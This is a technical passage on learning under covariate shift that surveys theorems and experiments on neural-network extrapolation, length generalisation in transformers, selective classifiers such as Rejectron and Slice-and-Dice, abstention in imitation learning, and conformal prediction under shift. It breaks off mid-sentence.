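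### Checking for interactions

All these guarantees assume that the additive or bilinear form also holds for the unseen combinations. For additive functions that fit imperfectly, Dong and Ma prove

(test error) ≤ (8τ + 4) × ε + 4τ × (training error)

where ε bounds the mean squared error of the best additive function over an equal mixture of training and test inputs. With τ = 3, the right-hand side is 28ε plus 12 times the training error. Like the joint error, ε depends on test labels that the learner does not have.

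The three observed cells of the farm table provide no evidence about ε, because an additive function can fit any three numbers there. A larger table may provide some, because whenever four observed cells form a rectangle, additivity requires the two pairs of opposite corners to have equal sums. A connected table with r rows and s columns allows one independent check for every observed cell beyond the first r + s − 1. With 1,000 observed cells, the table of 100 rows and 100 columns allows 801 checks. With 199, the fewest that can identify an additive function, it allows none, so the data cannot refute additivity.

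Passing many checks shows that the factors rarely interact in the observed combinations. A stronger test is to hide an entire observed block and predict it from the rest. Success is evidence about the missing block only if the missing combinations resemble the hidden ones, and combinations are often missing for a reason. If doctors know that two drugs are dangerous together, they avoid prescribing both. Hospital records may then contain thousands of patients who took one of the drugs safely and none who took both, the only combination that causes harm.

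Subject knowledge may justify a limit on the size of an interaction even when it cannot rule one out. If irrigation changes the effect of fertiliser by at most 1 tonne, the missing yield lies between 6 and 8 tonnes, which excludes the multiplicative answer of 10. Carefully measuring one harvest with both treatments could also distinguish 7 from 10 tonnes, but that measurement would be a test label.

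## What trained neural networks do on inputs outside the support

An ordinary neural network is not restricted to additive or bilinear functions. Dong and Ma showed with a single ReLU unit that the training data then do not determine the network's values at unseen inputs. But each training run ends with one function. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the training error, reaches some of the functions that fit the data and never reaches others. Researchers call this preference the *implicit bias* of the training method.

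A theorem about implicit bias describes the function that training selects. It guarantees low error outside the support only if the true rule has the same form there as the selected function. The q0/2 lower bound still holds, since it applies to every learner.

### Straight lines along every ray

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, describe the bias of ReLU networks far from the training data. They analyse a two-layer network in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, the limit in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and is trained in infinitesimal steps. Training in this limit behaves like a kernel method.

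Choose a direction v and move outwards from the origin along the points tv. The theorem states that for every step h > 0,

(f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h → β_v as t → ∞

where f is the trained network and the slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction. The left-hand side comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε. Every ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it must become straight eventually. The theorem adds a rate. In experiments with many depths, widths and learning rates, the networks became straight almost as soon as they left the training range, where a straight line explained more than 99% of the variance in their predictions.

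A ReLU network can match a function far outside the support only if that function is nearly linear along each ray from the origin. Take f(x) = x² on [0, 1]. A network that continued along the tangent at x = 1 would predict 2x − 1, which is off by (x − 1)². The error would be 0.0625 at x = 1.25 and 4 at x = 3. Xu and colleagues found that networks generally extrapolated poorly on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks did well on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the features, which is linear along each ray from the origin.

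Even when the target is linear, extrapolation depends on where the training data lie. In the same regime, a second theorem guarantees that a network learning a linear function without a constant term converges to it everywhere if the training support contains a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. The running example fails this condition because it has no negative inputs, but subtracting 0.5 from every input would satisfy it. Linear regression would need only two distinct inputs to identify the line, but a network can also represent curves, which the training data must rule out. In the experiments, errors on linear targets were much larger when one feature was constant in training or when some features took only negative values. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations do harm by leaving some directions out of the training data, as when camels appear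 only in deserts in the training images.

Other activation functions produce different biases. Networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, but failed on other functions. A two-layer network with units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic, but a four-layer network with the same units did not, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

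Kalavasis and colleagues compared two such biases on the function sin(2πx) × sin(2πy). They drew training inputs uniformly from the rectangle with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. A polynomial of degree 20 and a six-layer ReLU network with 110 units both learned the function inside the rectangle. When plotted with x and y between −5 and 5, the polynomial continued the wave pattern over much of the surrounding region, while the network stopped following it immediately outside the rectangle.

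The result agrees with Kalavasis and colleagues' transfer inequality for polynomials, but the evidence is contour plots for two target functions, with no error figures. The polynomial must also fail far from the origin, where it grows without limit while the sine wave stays between −1 and 1. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether the network failed because of its structure or because of something else in the experiment. The ray theorem suggests that the structure is responsible, at least far from the data, because a function that is straight along rays cannot follow a wave.

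### Building the nonlinear step into the network

Some networks do extrapolate on nonlinear tasks. Graph neural networks, which process a graph by passing information between neighbouring nodes, have found shortest paths in graphs larger than any in their training data. Xu and colleagues explain this with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which updates the distance to a node u by the rule

distance to u in k steps = min over neighbours v of (distance to v in k − 1 steps + length of the edge from v to u)

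If the architecture takes the minimum over the neighbours, the trained part only has to add two numbers, which is a linear operation. The more common architecture sums over the neighbours, so its trained part has to approximate the minimum, which is not linear.

The version with the built-in minimum extrapolated well to graphs with unseen sizes, structures and edge lengths. The summing version did not, although the two differed much less inside the training range. In a third task, predicting the motion of bodies under gravity, the network received the gravitational pull between each pair of bodies as an extra input. This added no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it left only linear steps to learn and improved extrapolation.

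The errors also depended on the training graphs. In a related task, finding the largest number of neighbours of any node, errors were higher after training on cycles or ladders, where all or nearly all nodes have the same number of neighbours. Someone also has to choose the right nonlinear step, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge often takes expert knowledge or a long search through possible models.

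### The lowest-degree function that fits

Trained networks show a different bias on yes-or-no features. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) considers inputs whose features are all −1 or 1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of distinct features, and the degree of a product is the number of features in it. The learner sees every input except those in a withheld set and fits the labels perfectly. Of the many functions that fit, the *min-degree interpolator* puts as little weight as possible on the products of highest degree, then as little as possible on those of the next-highest degree, and so on.

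Suppose that the true function is x₁x₂ and that the learner never sees inputs with x₁ = x₂ = −1. The other three combinations have these labels:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 (withheld) | −3 |

The min-degree interpolator, x₁ + x₂ − 1, fits the data perfectly but predicts −3 for the withheld combination, where the true value is 1. The same additive rule would predict 7 tonnes for the empty cell in the farm example. A learner with this bias includes interactions between features only when it cannot fit the data without them.

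Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this function in the *random features* model, a two-layer network that trains only its output weights. They assume that the true function and the withheld set depend on a fixed number of features while the total number d grows, and they place a condition on the activation function. In a randomly chosen unit, the squared coefficient of any particular product of k features is of order 1/dᵏ, so the output weights need a sum of squares of order dᵏ to represent that product. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it uses high-degree products only where the fit requires them. With ReLU units the preference for low degrees is weaker, because the coefficients do not shrink steadily with the degree.

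For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on 15 features, with attention in both directions between positions. In three tasks, including the one in the table, the average result over ten runs was very close to the min-degree interpolator. An ordinary network with four hidden layers learned a mixture that kept some weight on the higher-degree product.

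Small design changes altered the outcome. When each position could attend only to earlier ones and the network had no positional information, the result depended on the positions of the relevant features. For the target x₀x₁ with x₀ fixed at 1 in training, the average learned function was 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁. At x₀ = −1 this equals −0.10x₁, whereas the target is −x₁ and the min-degree interpolator gives x₁. When x₁ was fixed instead of x₀, the min-degree bias returned almost completely.

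The number of irrelevant features also affects which function a network learns. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on a product of four features with one of them fixed. With no other features, it almost recovered the true product. When they added a few irrelevant features, it learned the min-degree interpolator, which fits the training labels equally well.

### How long training error remains a guide

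The bias also changes during training. Kalavasis and colleagues study a linear target in n features, one of which is always 1 in training but can be −1 in the test. The learner is a *diagonal linear network*, where each feature's coefficient is a product of several weights. They prove that the test error is at most a constant times the training error up to a critical time, which grows at least as fast as log n. After that time, too much of the remaining error comes from a single feature to satisfy the condition that their inequality for binary features requires.

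An idealised example shows why. Let the target be the sum of 100 features. The fixed feature always adds 1 in training, so the network can represent its effect as a constant. Abbe and colleagues show that a network with small initial weights does this early in training. Suppose each of the other 99 coefficients is still too small by r. The mean squared training error is then 99r², but the test error is 99r² + 2, because the network is off by a further 2 whenever the fixed feature is −1.

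| r | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 2.01 |

The training and test errors are nearly equal at first, but by the last row the test error is about 200 times the training error. Stopping early would not have helped, because the test error falls throughout. From the critical time on, a low training error no longer implies a low test error.

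### Sequences longer than any in training

Length generalisation is the most familiar practical case of test mass outside the support. A model trains on sequences up to some length and must handle longer ones. The rule that determines the answers, such as addition, stays the same, so this is covariate shift. If every test sequence is longer than every training sequence, all the test mass lies outside the support and q0 = 1.

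Abbe and colleagues apply the min-degree bias to parity, the product of all the features. They define an input's length as its number of −1s, because a 1 does not change a product. The table above shows the smallest case, where training inputs contain at most one −1. For a product of k features and training inputs with at most r entries equal to −1, the min-degree interpolator's mean squared test error exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient "k − 1 choose r". With k = 15 and r = 10, the error is more than a million, although the labels are only 1 and −1. The ordinary network they trained on 15 features followed this bias only approximately, but it also learned less of the full product and more of the low-degree terms as the training inputs got shorter.

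Results on addition are mixed. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 experiments by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did produce length generalisation to 60 digits. Beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference.

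Theorists have therefore asked how long the training sequences must be. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner eventually succeeds on every task expressible in C-RASP, a counting language, but they did not specify the length required. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first quantitative bounds. These apply to modified transformers with one or two layers and guarantee success when shorter training sequences can reproduce the network's internal behaviour on longer ones.

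Yang and colleagues show that, in general, no algorithm can compute how long training strings must be to guarantee correct labels at every length. This holds even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. Their learner sees the correct label of every string up to length N, knows an upper limit on the size of the true program, and chooses a program within that limit that fits all the labels. A sufficient N always exists, because each limit allows only finitely many programs and some finite length is enough to distinguish all those that differ, but it cannot be computed from the size limit.

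For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, the proof by Yang and colleagues constructs a program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. Anyone who could compute N could therefore find out whether the equation has a solution by checking the program on all strings up to that length. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution for all such equations.

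The theorem applies to transformers whose numerical precision inside attention grows with input length. If precision is fixed everywhere, there is a computable bound on the training length needed, but it is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs do require strings that long. Yang and colleagues argue that real training on limited data should be harder still, which is right for a guarantee that covers every program of a given size. A trained network can still succeed on a particular task even if no one can compute in advance the training length that would guarantee it.

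In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) bound the length and the number of training strings together. They assume fixed precision, no position information, a target that the learner's network can represent exactly, and strings drawn uniformly at random. They first prove that if two such transformers agree on all strings up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. A machine that tracks where the two disagree can never return to a state it has left, so if they disagree on any string, they also disagree on one of at most C letters.

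With a finite sample, the learner can only expect to agree on most strings. If it trains on N strings of length up to K, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on random strings up to any greater length is at most

ρB / (N × a(K))

Here B grows with the size of the networks and with log(1/δ), ρ is at most 2, and a(K) is the probability that K random letters include at least C occurrences of one particular letter. Suppose the alphabet has two letters and C = 10. Then a(K) is about 0.001 for K = 10, 0.59 for K = 20, and 0.98 for K = 30. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of 600, but increasing it to 30 reduces the number by only another 40%. In experiments with test strings five times as long as the training strings, longer training strings could help more than additional ones.

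For realistic networks, the guaranteed lengths are enormous. One of the two formulas for C contains the number of representable values raised to a power just above the dimension of an attention head. For 16-bit numbers and a dimension of 64, this term exceeds 10³⁰⁰. The other formula grows moderately with depth for a two-letter alphabet but extremely fast for a language model's vocabulary. The guarantee also concerns random test strings, nearly all of which lead the machine into a state it never leaves. A thousand repetitions of the same letter is so improbable that the network could be wrong on that string without violating the theorem.

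Henry and colleagues also model the implicit bias itself. One of their two idealised learners tries random weights until some set fits the data perfectly. Simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so this learner tends to find them. If its network has width 1,000 and the target needs only width 10, the leading term in the number of samples it needs is of order 10 × 1,000 instead of 1,000². The theorem does not cover gradient descent, which may share this preference.

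### Whether practical success refutes the pessimistic theorems

Some networks can add 60-digit numbers after training on 30-digit ones, or find paths in unfamiliar graphs. Adcock and colleagues found that others can predict wing weights beyond the training range. These results seem to contradict the claim that nothing can be learned outside the support without further assumptions.

Successful extrapolation is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which prove only that every learner fails under some rule. A success shows that the learner's bias matched the task. The experiments above support this reading, since the same kind of network that extrapolated linear functions failed on quadratics, and networks that failed on shortest paths succeeded once a minimum replaced a sum.

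Explaining extrapolation by how well a network's bias matches the target is informative only when someone describes the bias before seeing the test labels. Otherwise, any result can be explained afterwards as a match or a mismatch. Xu and colleagues met this condition when they used the ray theorem to predict which architectures should extrapolate. The min-degree bias likewise predicts which wrong answer a network will give. Zhou and colleagues have conjectured that transformers generalise to longer sequences when the task has a short program in RASP-L, a language designed to express what transformers compute easily. Their conjecture competes with the min-degree account. On one task with no irrelevant features, transformers did not learn the min-degree interpolator, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that they learned the shortest RASP-L program instead.

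Worst-case rules may be rare among the tasks people care about, and if networks have extrapolated well on many similar tasks, that is a reason to expect success on the next one. But this evidence requires labels from outside the training support on those other tasks, and it depends on which tasks count as similar. Even within the single task of addition, the experiments had different outcomes after training on 15 digits and after training on 30.

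## Learners that may decline to predict on some inputs

The lower bound of q0/2 holds for learners that must answer on every input. A *selective classifier*, which may decline to answer, consists of a classifier h and a set A of inputs. It outputs h(x) when x is in A and rejects x otherwise. Chow studied such classifiers for character recognition in 1957. Most later work assumed that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so the classifier abstains mainly where labels are noisy or hard to learn. Under covariate shift, it can also abstain where the training labels do not determine the correct answer.

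A useful guarantee has to limit errors and rejections together, because a learner can avoid all errors by rejecting every input, and one that never rejects can be wrong on every input outside the training support.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues count rejections on training-like inputs and errors on test inputs:

rej_P = P(x not in A)

err_Q = Q(x in A and h(x) ≠ f(x))

The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It *PQ-learns* a class H if for every ε and δ there is a sample size n such that, for all distributions P and Q and every f in H,

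Pr[ rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The sample size and running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The definition puts no condition on P and Q, so their supports may be disjoint.

Most users would rather have a limit on rejected test inputs, but no learner can promise one for all P and Q. If the supports are disjoint and the class does not determine the test labels, the learner may have to reject every test input to avoid errors. A limit on rej_P is achievable, and it also restricts rejections under Q:

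rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q)

Here TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between a set's probability under P and under Q. It is 0 if P equals Q, 0.2 in the running example, and 1 if the supports are disjoint, in which case the inequality holds even if the learner rejects everything. A second inequality covers the test inputs whose density ratio is at most B. The learner rejects such inputs with probability at most B × rej_P, whatever the other test inputs are. The learner can also estimate rej_Q from unlabelled test inputs, and could reject the whole test set if that rate is too high.

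Disjoint supports do not always lead to rejections. In the earlier two-hospital example, the functions in H ignore the corner with the hospital's name. If A ignores it too, rej_Q equals rej_P.

### Why the learner needs test inputs

Abstention alone is not enough, as an example with intervals shows. Suppose that some training inputs have label 1. The true interval then contains everything between the leftmost and the rightmost of them, and each endpoint lies in the gap between a training input with label 1 and its neighbour with label 0. If the learner rejects those two gaps, it makes no errors at all, and it needs no test inputs to do so. (If there is no label 0 on one side, it rejects everything beyond the last label 1.)

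If every training label is 0, the true interval may lie in any of the n + 1 gaps between and around the training inputs. A learner that rejects all the gaps rejects nearly every new input, including those from P. Answering 0 everywhere fails if the test inputs are concentrated in the gap that contains the interval.

Goldwasser and colleagues use unlabelled test inputs to choose which gaps to reject. Their learner rejects every gap with more than k test inputs and answers 0 elsewhere. The interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors on the test sample. It also rejects fewer than n/k gaps, because there are only n test inputs. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, it errs on at most 1% of the test sample and rejects fewer than 100 gaps. Even the 100 largest gaps together usually hold only about 6% of the training probability.

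In some applications, test inputs arrive in batches, so the learner has access to a whole batch before it predicts. In others, it must predict immediately, but a later check can still be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a filter for offensive images that runs daily and flags rejected images for inspection.

### The Rejectron algorithm

*Rejectron* does the same for any class H. It has a tolerance ε and proceeds as follows:

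1. Fit a classifier h from H to the labelled training inputs. Because f belongs to H, some function fits perfectly, and h makes no training errors.
2. Among the functions in H that agree with h on every training input, find the function c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test sample, reject every input where c and h differ, including inputs not in the sample, and return to step 2.
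4. Otherwise stop, and answer h(x) on all inputs not yet rejected.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

Any program that finds the function in H with the fewest errors on given data can perform the search in step 2. The data for this step contain n + 1 copies of each training input, with h's label, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the label opposite to h's. A function that disagrees with h on any training input makes at least n + 1 errors, while h itself makes at most n. The function with the fewest errors therefore agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.

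In the running example with a true threshold at 0.5, Rejectron predicts on inputs above 1 only if the class H and the training labels together determine the labels there. If H contains only thresholds, any c that agrees with h on the training inputs can differ from it only in a tiny gap around 0.5, so Rejectron stops at once and correctly predicts 1 for inputs above 1. If H contains intervals, one function outputs 1 from 0.5 onwards and another returns to 0 just after the largest training input. They differ on about 20% of the test inputs, so with ε = 0.1 Rejectron rejects the inputs above 1.

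Goldwasser and colleagues also propose *URejectron*, which chooses which inputs to reject without using training labels. It looks for pairs of functions in H that agree on all training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It can be combined with any separately trained classifier, but it can reject more inputs than necessary. For example, thresholds at 1.01 and 1.3 agree on [0, 1], so URejectron rejects most inputs beyond 1 even when the training labels show that the true threshold is at 0.5.

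### The guarantee and its price

The true function f is a candidate in step 2 because f and h both fit all the training labels. So when Rejectron stops, the accepted inputs on which f and h disagree make up at most a fraction ε of the test sample. These disagreements are exactly h's errors on accepted inputs, although the algorithm has never seen a test label.

The limit on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input. A is the set where h and fewer than 1/ε other functions from H all agree, and sets of this form have complexity of order d/ε. As in ordinary PAC learning, if such a set contains all n training inputs, it very probably contains most fresh inputs from P too. The share it misses is of order d/(nε), up to logarithms. A larger ε allows more errors but fewer rejections, and the two limits are of the same order, up to logarithms, when ε is about √(d/n).

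Theorem 5.2 gives constants. Let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

If Rejectron runs with tolerance ε*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, it rejects at most a fraction ε* of training-like inputs (rej_P) and errs on at most a fraction 2ε* of test inputs (err_Q). For d = 10, n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, ε* is 0.099, so these limits are about 10% and 20%.

Unions of up to five intervals have VC dimension 10, so these figures apply to them in the running example. The total variation inequality then limits the rejection rate on test inputs to about 0.30. The density ratio inequality lowers this limit slightly to 0.28, because the ratio is 0.8 inside the support. But the test error limit of 0.20 is no improvement on the trivial bound, which is nearly the same and requires no rejections. For thresholds, with d = 1, the limit on the test error is 0.063. The guarantee is more valuable when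 most test inputs lie outside the training support, because the trivial bound is then close to 1.

Halving ε* takes about four times as many examples, whereas the error in ordinary realizable learning shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable. For every d there are a class of VC dimension d and distributions P and Q for which every learner has, under some f in the class,

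(expected value of rej_P + err_Q) ≥ K√(d/n)

with K a positive constant. Unlimited unlabelled test inputs do not help, since P and Q are fixed and the learner may know them.

Such a loss can arise when n = 100,000 and there are 1,000 rare inputs, each with training probability 1/100,000. The remaining training inputs are all identical and have label 0. Test inputs are uniform on the rare inputs, ten of which have label 1. The training sample misses about 37% of the rare inputs. If the learner rejects those it missed, it rejects 0.37% of training-like inputs. If it answers 0 on them, it misclassifies 0.37% of test inputs on average. Any mixture of the two policies gives the same total of rejection and error rates. Here d = 10 and √(d/n) is 0.01. The test inputs all lie inside the training support and the density ratio is only 100, so the slower rate can apply even with overlap. However, the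 constants differ greatly, as the theorem's upper limit on the total is 0.30, about 80 times the loss in this example.

### Adversaries and noise

A second version of the guarantee replaces Q with an adversary. The learner first fits h. Then n fresh inputs are drawn from P, and an adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm can replace any number of them with inputs of its choice. The learner chooses A after these replacements. With the same d, n and confidence, the learner errs on at most 5.9% of the resulting test set. At most 5.9% of the original fresh inputs fall outside A, so the learner also rejects few unmodified inputs.

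The learner must choose A after seeing the test set. Otherwise, the adversary could find one input in A where the prediction is wrong and submit it n times.

The guarantee weakens quickly when no function in H is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues study an agnostic setting in which some f in H has error at most η on both training and test data, and the learner knows η. For some classes of VC dimension 1, the expected sum of rejections and errors can be at least √(η/8), whatever the learner does.

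A small case explains the square root. Take η = 0.01 and ten blocks of inputs, each with 1% of the training probability and 10% of the test probability. All training labels are 0. In the test data, one unknown block has label 1, and f outputs 1 on exactly that block, so f has training error 0.01 and test error 0. The learner can reject all ten blocks, which make up 10% of the training distribution, or accept them all and misclassify 10% of test inputs. Either way, it loses 0.1, which is √η. (The labels in the unknown block change between training and test, which this setting allows but covariate shift does not.)

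Rejectron comes within a constant factor of the lower bound, but the constant matters. For η = 0.01 and unlimited data, the theorem allows a test error rate of 0.30 and a rejection rate of 0.57. The guarantee is therefore nearly useless for a model that is right 99% of the time, which would be accurate enough for most users.

Random label noise is less of an obstacle. If each training label is flipped independently with a probability below a fixed limit less than 1/2, the learner can use extra data to clean the labels and then run Rejectron as before. The number of extra examples grows as dn², which is 10¹¹ for d = 10 and n = 100,000, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

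### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each test set consisted of new lower-case letters from the same source. The other half of the first set consisted of capitals. For the other half of the second set, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed very slightly.

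The experiments used a one-round version of URejectron, which trains a classifier to tell test images from training images and rejects those that look most like test images. With suitable cut-offs, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it accepted from both test sets.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns its rejection rule from training data alone. It rejected 21% of ordinary letters. On the set with capitals, it rejected 46% of the images, which implies that it rejected about 71% of the capitals, and its error rate was 0.81%. On the adversarial set, it rejected 24% and had an error rate of 77%. This error rate presumably refers to the near-copies alone, since they make up only half the set. Each near-copy looks like an ordinary letter, so the attack can be detected only from the unusual number of near-copies, which cannot be learned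 from the training data.

So a rule learned without test inputs handled the natural shift to capital letters and failed only against deliberately repeated images. Thousands of almost identical images are also easy to recognise as a group, so an adversary who varied them more would be a harder test of the simple one-round method, which does not have Rejectron's guarantee.

Rejections can also do harm. If a training set contains few faces with dark skin, a selective classifier may abstain on many dark-skinned people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse training data, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

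### Slice-and-Dice

Rejectron relies on a program that can minimise errors on its artificial data, even when no function in H fits that data perfectly. This is the computational task of agnostic learning, and no efficient algorithm is known for many classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that PQ learning is equivalent to a less demanding task, *reliable learning*, which tolerates errors on one side only.

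A positive reliable learner receives data with arbitrary labels and must find a function that almost never outputs 1 on an example with label 0. This function may miss only slightly more examples with label 1 than the best function in H that never makes this error. This goal suits a spam filter that may let some spam through but must not delete real messages. A negative reliable learner does the same with the labels swapped, and a class is reliably learnable if it has both kinds of learner.

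Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, *Slice-and-Dice*, first fits a classifier c to the training data. It then splits the inputs into two slices, those where c outputs 0 and those where c outputs 1. In the first slice, it builds a dataset in which half the examples are training inputs with their true labels and the other half are test inputs, all labeled 1. A positive reliable learner finds a function that outputs 1 on many of these test inputs but on almost no training inputs with label 0. Slice-and-Dice rejects the inputs where this function outputs 1 and repeats the step on the remaining test inputs. It stops when a new function would remove less than a fraction ε/2 of them, or when few are left. It processes the second slice in the same way, with the labels exchanged.

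The method works because f never outputs 1 on an example with label 0 in this dataset, since its labels on training inputs are correct and every test input has label 1. The reliable learner must therefore mark nearly as many test inputs as f does. In the first slice, f outputs 1 on exactly the test inputs that c gets wrong. While many such mistakes remain, the next round rejects a substantial share of the test inputs. For ε = 0.1, each slice takes at most about 46 rounds.

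Without slicing, the learner may find no function in H that separates the new test inputs from the training inputs, as in this example with four points in the plane. Let H contain the half-planes whose boundary passes through the origin. The training inputs are u = (1, 0) and −u, and the test inputs also include v = (0, 1) and −v. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so the learner should reject v and −v and keep the other two. But no half-plane in H can pick out both v and −v, because each one gives them opposite labels. After slicing, each slice contains one training point and one new point, which a half-plane in H can separate.

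Conversely, a PQ learner can be turned into a positive reliable learner. Inputs with label 0 in the reliable learning problem become the training data, and inputs with label 1 become the unlabelled test inputs. The best function without false positives labels all the training data correctly, so it can take the place of f. The reduction then runs the PQ learner and replaces every rejection with the answer 1. Few inputs with label 0 get the answer 1, because the PQ learner rejects few inputs that resemble the training data. Mixing some label-0 inputs into the test sample keeps the PQ learner's errors on them low as well.

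Kalai and Kanade place PQ learning between ordinary PAC learning and agnostic learning in difficulty. For example, parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, seem easier to learn in the PQ model than in the agnostic one. If a test input is a sum of training inputs, added bit by bit modulo 2, its label is the sum of their labels modulo 2. A PQ learner can therefore efficiently label all such inputs and reject the rest. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn parities from noisy labels, and some cryptographic systems rely on this problem being hard.

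Conjunctions, which output 1 if certain bits are all 1, are easy to PAC-learn. But an efficient PQ learner for them would give an efficient way to PAC-learn ORs of conjunctions (DNF formulas), a problem open since Valiant's 1984 paper. These comparisons apply to learners that must work for every training distribution, and faster algorithms exist for some known distributions. The comparisons also concern only computing time, since the three kinds of learning require polynomially related numbers of examples.

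### Stopping in the middle of a task

In many applications, a program makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from an expert's demonstrations. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in a test environment. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where good drivers went but not how they moved the steering wheel.

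The learner outputs a policy and a rule for when to stop. The guarantee requires the learner to stop rarely in the training environment and to have low *regret* in the test environment. Regret is the learner's expected cost minus the expert's, both counted up to the stopping point.

Running Rejectron separately for every time step would require much stricter limits on errors and rejections at each step. The number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the number of steps, so a task with 100 steps would need 10,000 times as many as a single decision, even if the total loss over a run stays bounded. Goel and colleagues avoid this with *SeqRejectron*. For policies without randomness, the algorithm picks a base policy and a set of other policies, called *validators*, that all match every demonstration. The learner follows the base policy until some validator would choose a different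 action, and then stops.

The learner's regret is low if the validators usually stop it before the expert would have acted differently from the base policy. The expert's policy is unknown, but it is among those that match the demonstrations. A symmetry argument shows that a small set of validators is enough. Suppose an opponent draws a policy at random from some distribution over the matching policies, and the learner draws K validators from the same distribution. All K + 1 policies are equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the opponent's policy disagrees strictly before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1). By the minimax theorem, there is then a single randomized way of choosing validators that works about as well against every matching policy, including the expert's.

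The number of validators SeqRejectron uses does not depend on the number of steps or policies, and is at most 140 with a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The stopping rate and the regret (as a share of the largest possible total cost) are both of order √(log |Π| / n), where Π is the set of policies and n is the number of runs from each environment. For a single decision, Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound shows that this dependence on n is the best possible.

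If the expert acts partly at random, disagreement on a single action means little, so the algorithm adds up differences between action probabilities and stops when the total gets too large. This takes more data. If the learner chooses its policy from Π, halving the tolerance requires at least 8 times as many labelled demonstrations in the worst case. The proven guarantee for the stopped regret requires 32 times as many.

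Regret up to the stopping point excludes whatever happens afterwards, so a car that drives perfectly and then stops in the fast lane has low regret. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the learner stops, and regret includes the rest of the journey. This limits the risk that the learner hands over control too late for even the expert to recover, but it requires an expert who is ready to take over.

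### Prediction sets

A learner can also express uncertainty by predicting a set of labels instead of one. *Conformal prediction* constructs such sets from any model. In its simplest form, it sets aside labelled calibration examples and scores how badly the model's prediction fits each true label, for instance by the size of the error. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than roughly the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores. Without shift, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is.

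Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift in 2019, assuming that the learner knows the density ratio w. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, restate their weights. For a new input x, the score of calibration input xᵢ gets the weight

w(xᵢ) / (w(x) + Σ w(xⱼ))

where the sum runs over all calibration inputs. The new input's true label, and therefore its score, is unknown. The method treats that score as infinite and gives it the remaining weight, w(x) / (w(x) + Σ w(xⱼ)).

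In the running example, w is 0.8 throughout [0, 1], so the weights are equal there and the method gives ordinary conformal sets. Beyond 1, w(x) is infinite, so all the weight lies on the infinite score, the quantile is infinite, and the set contains every possible label. With α = 0.1, the sets contain the true label for at least 90% of test inputs inside the support and for all those outside, or at least 92% overall. A set with every label amounts to a rejection. The method rejects beyond 1 even when the true rule is a threshold at 0.5 and a threshold learner could answer correctly, because it does not use a hypothesis class that might identify the labels there.

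A large finite ratio w(x) also makes the set contain every label. With α = 0.1 and 99 calibration inputs of weight 1, this happens when w(x) exceeds 11.

The 1 − α guarantee is an average over calibration samples, and a user who has only one sample may be unlucky. Pournaderi and Xiang bound this risk. If w is at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the chance of missing the true label exceeds α by at most

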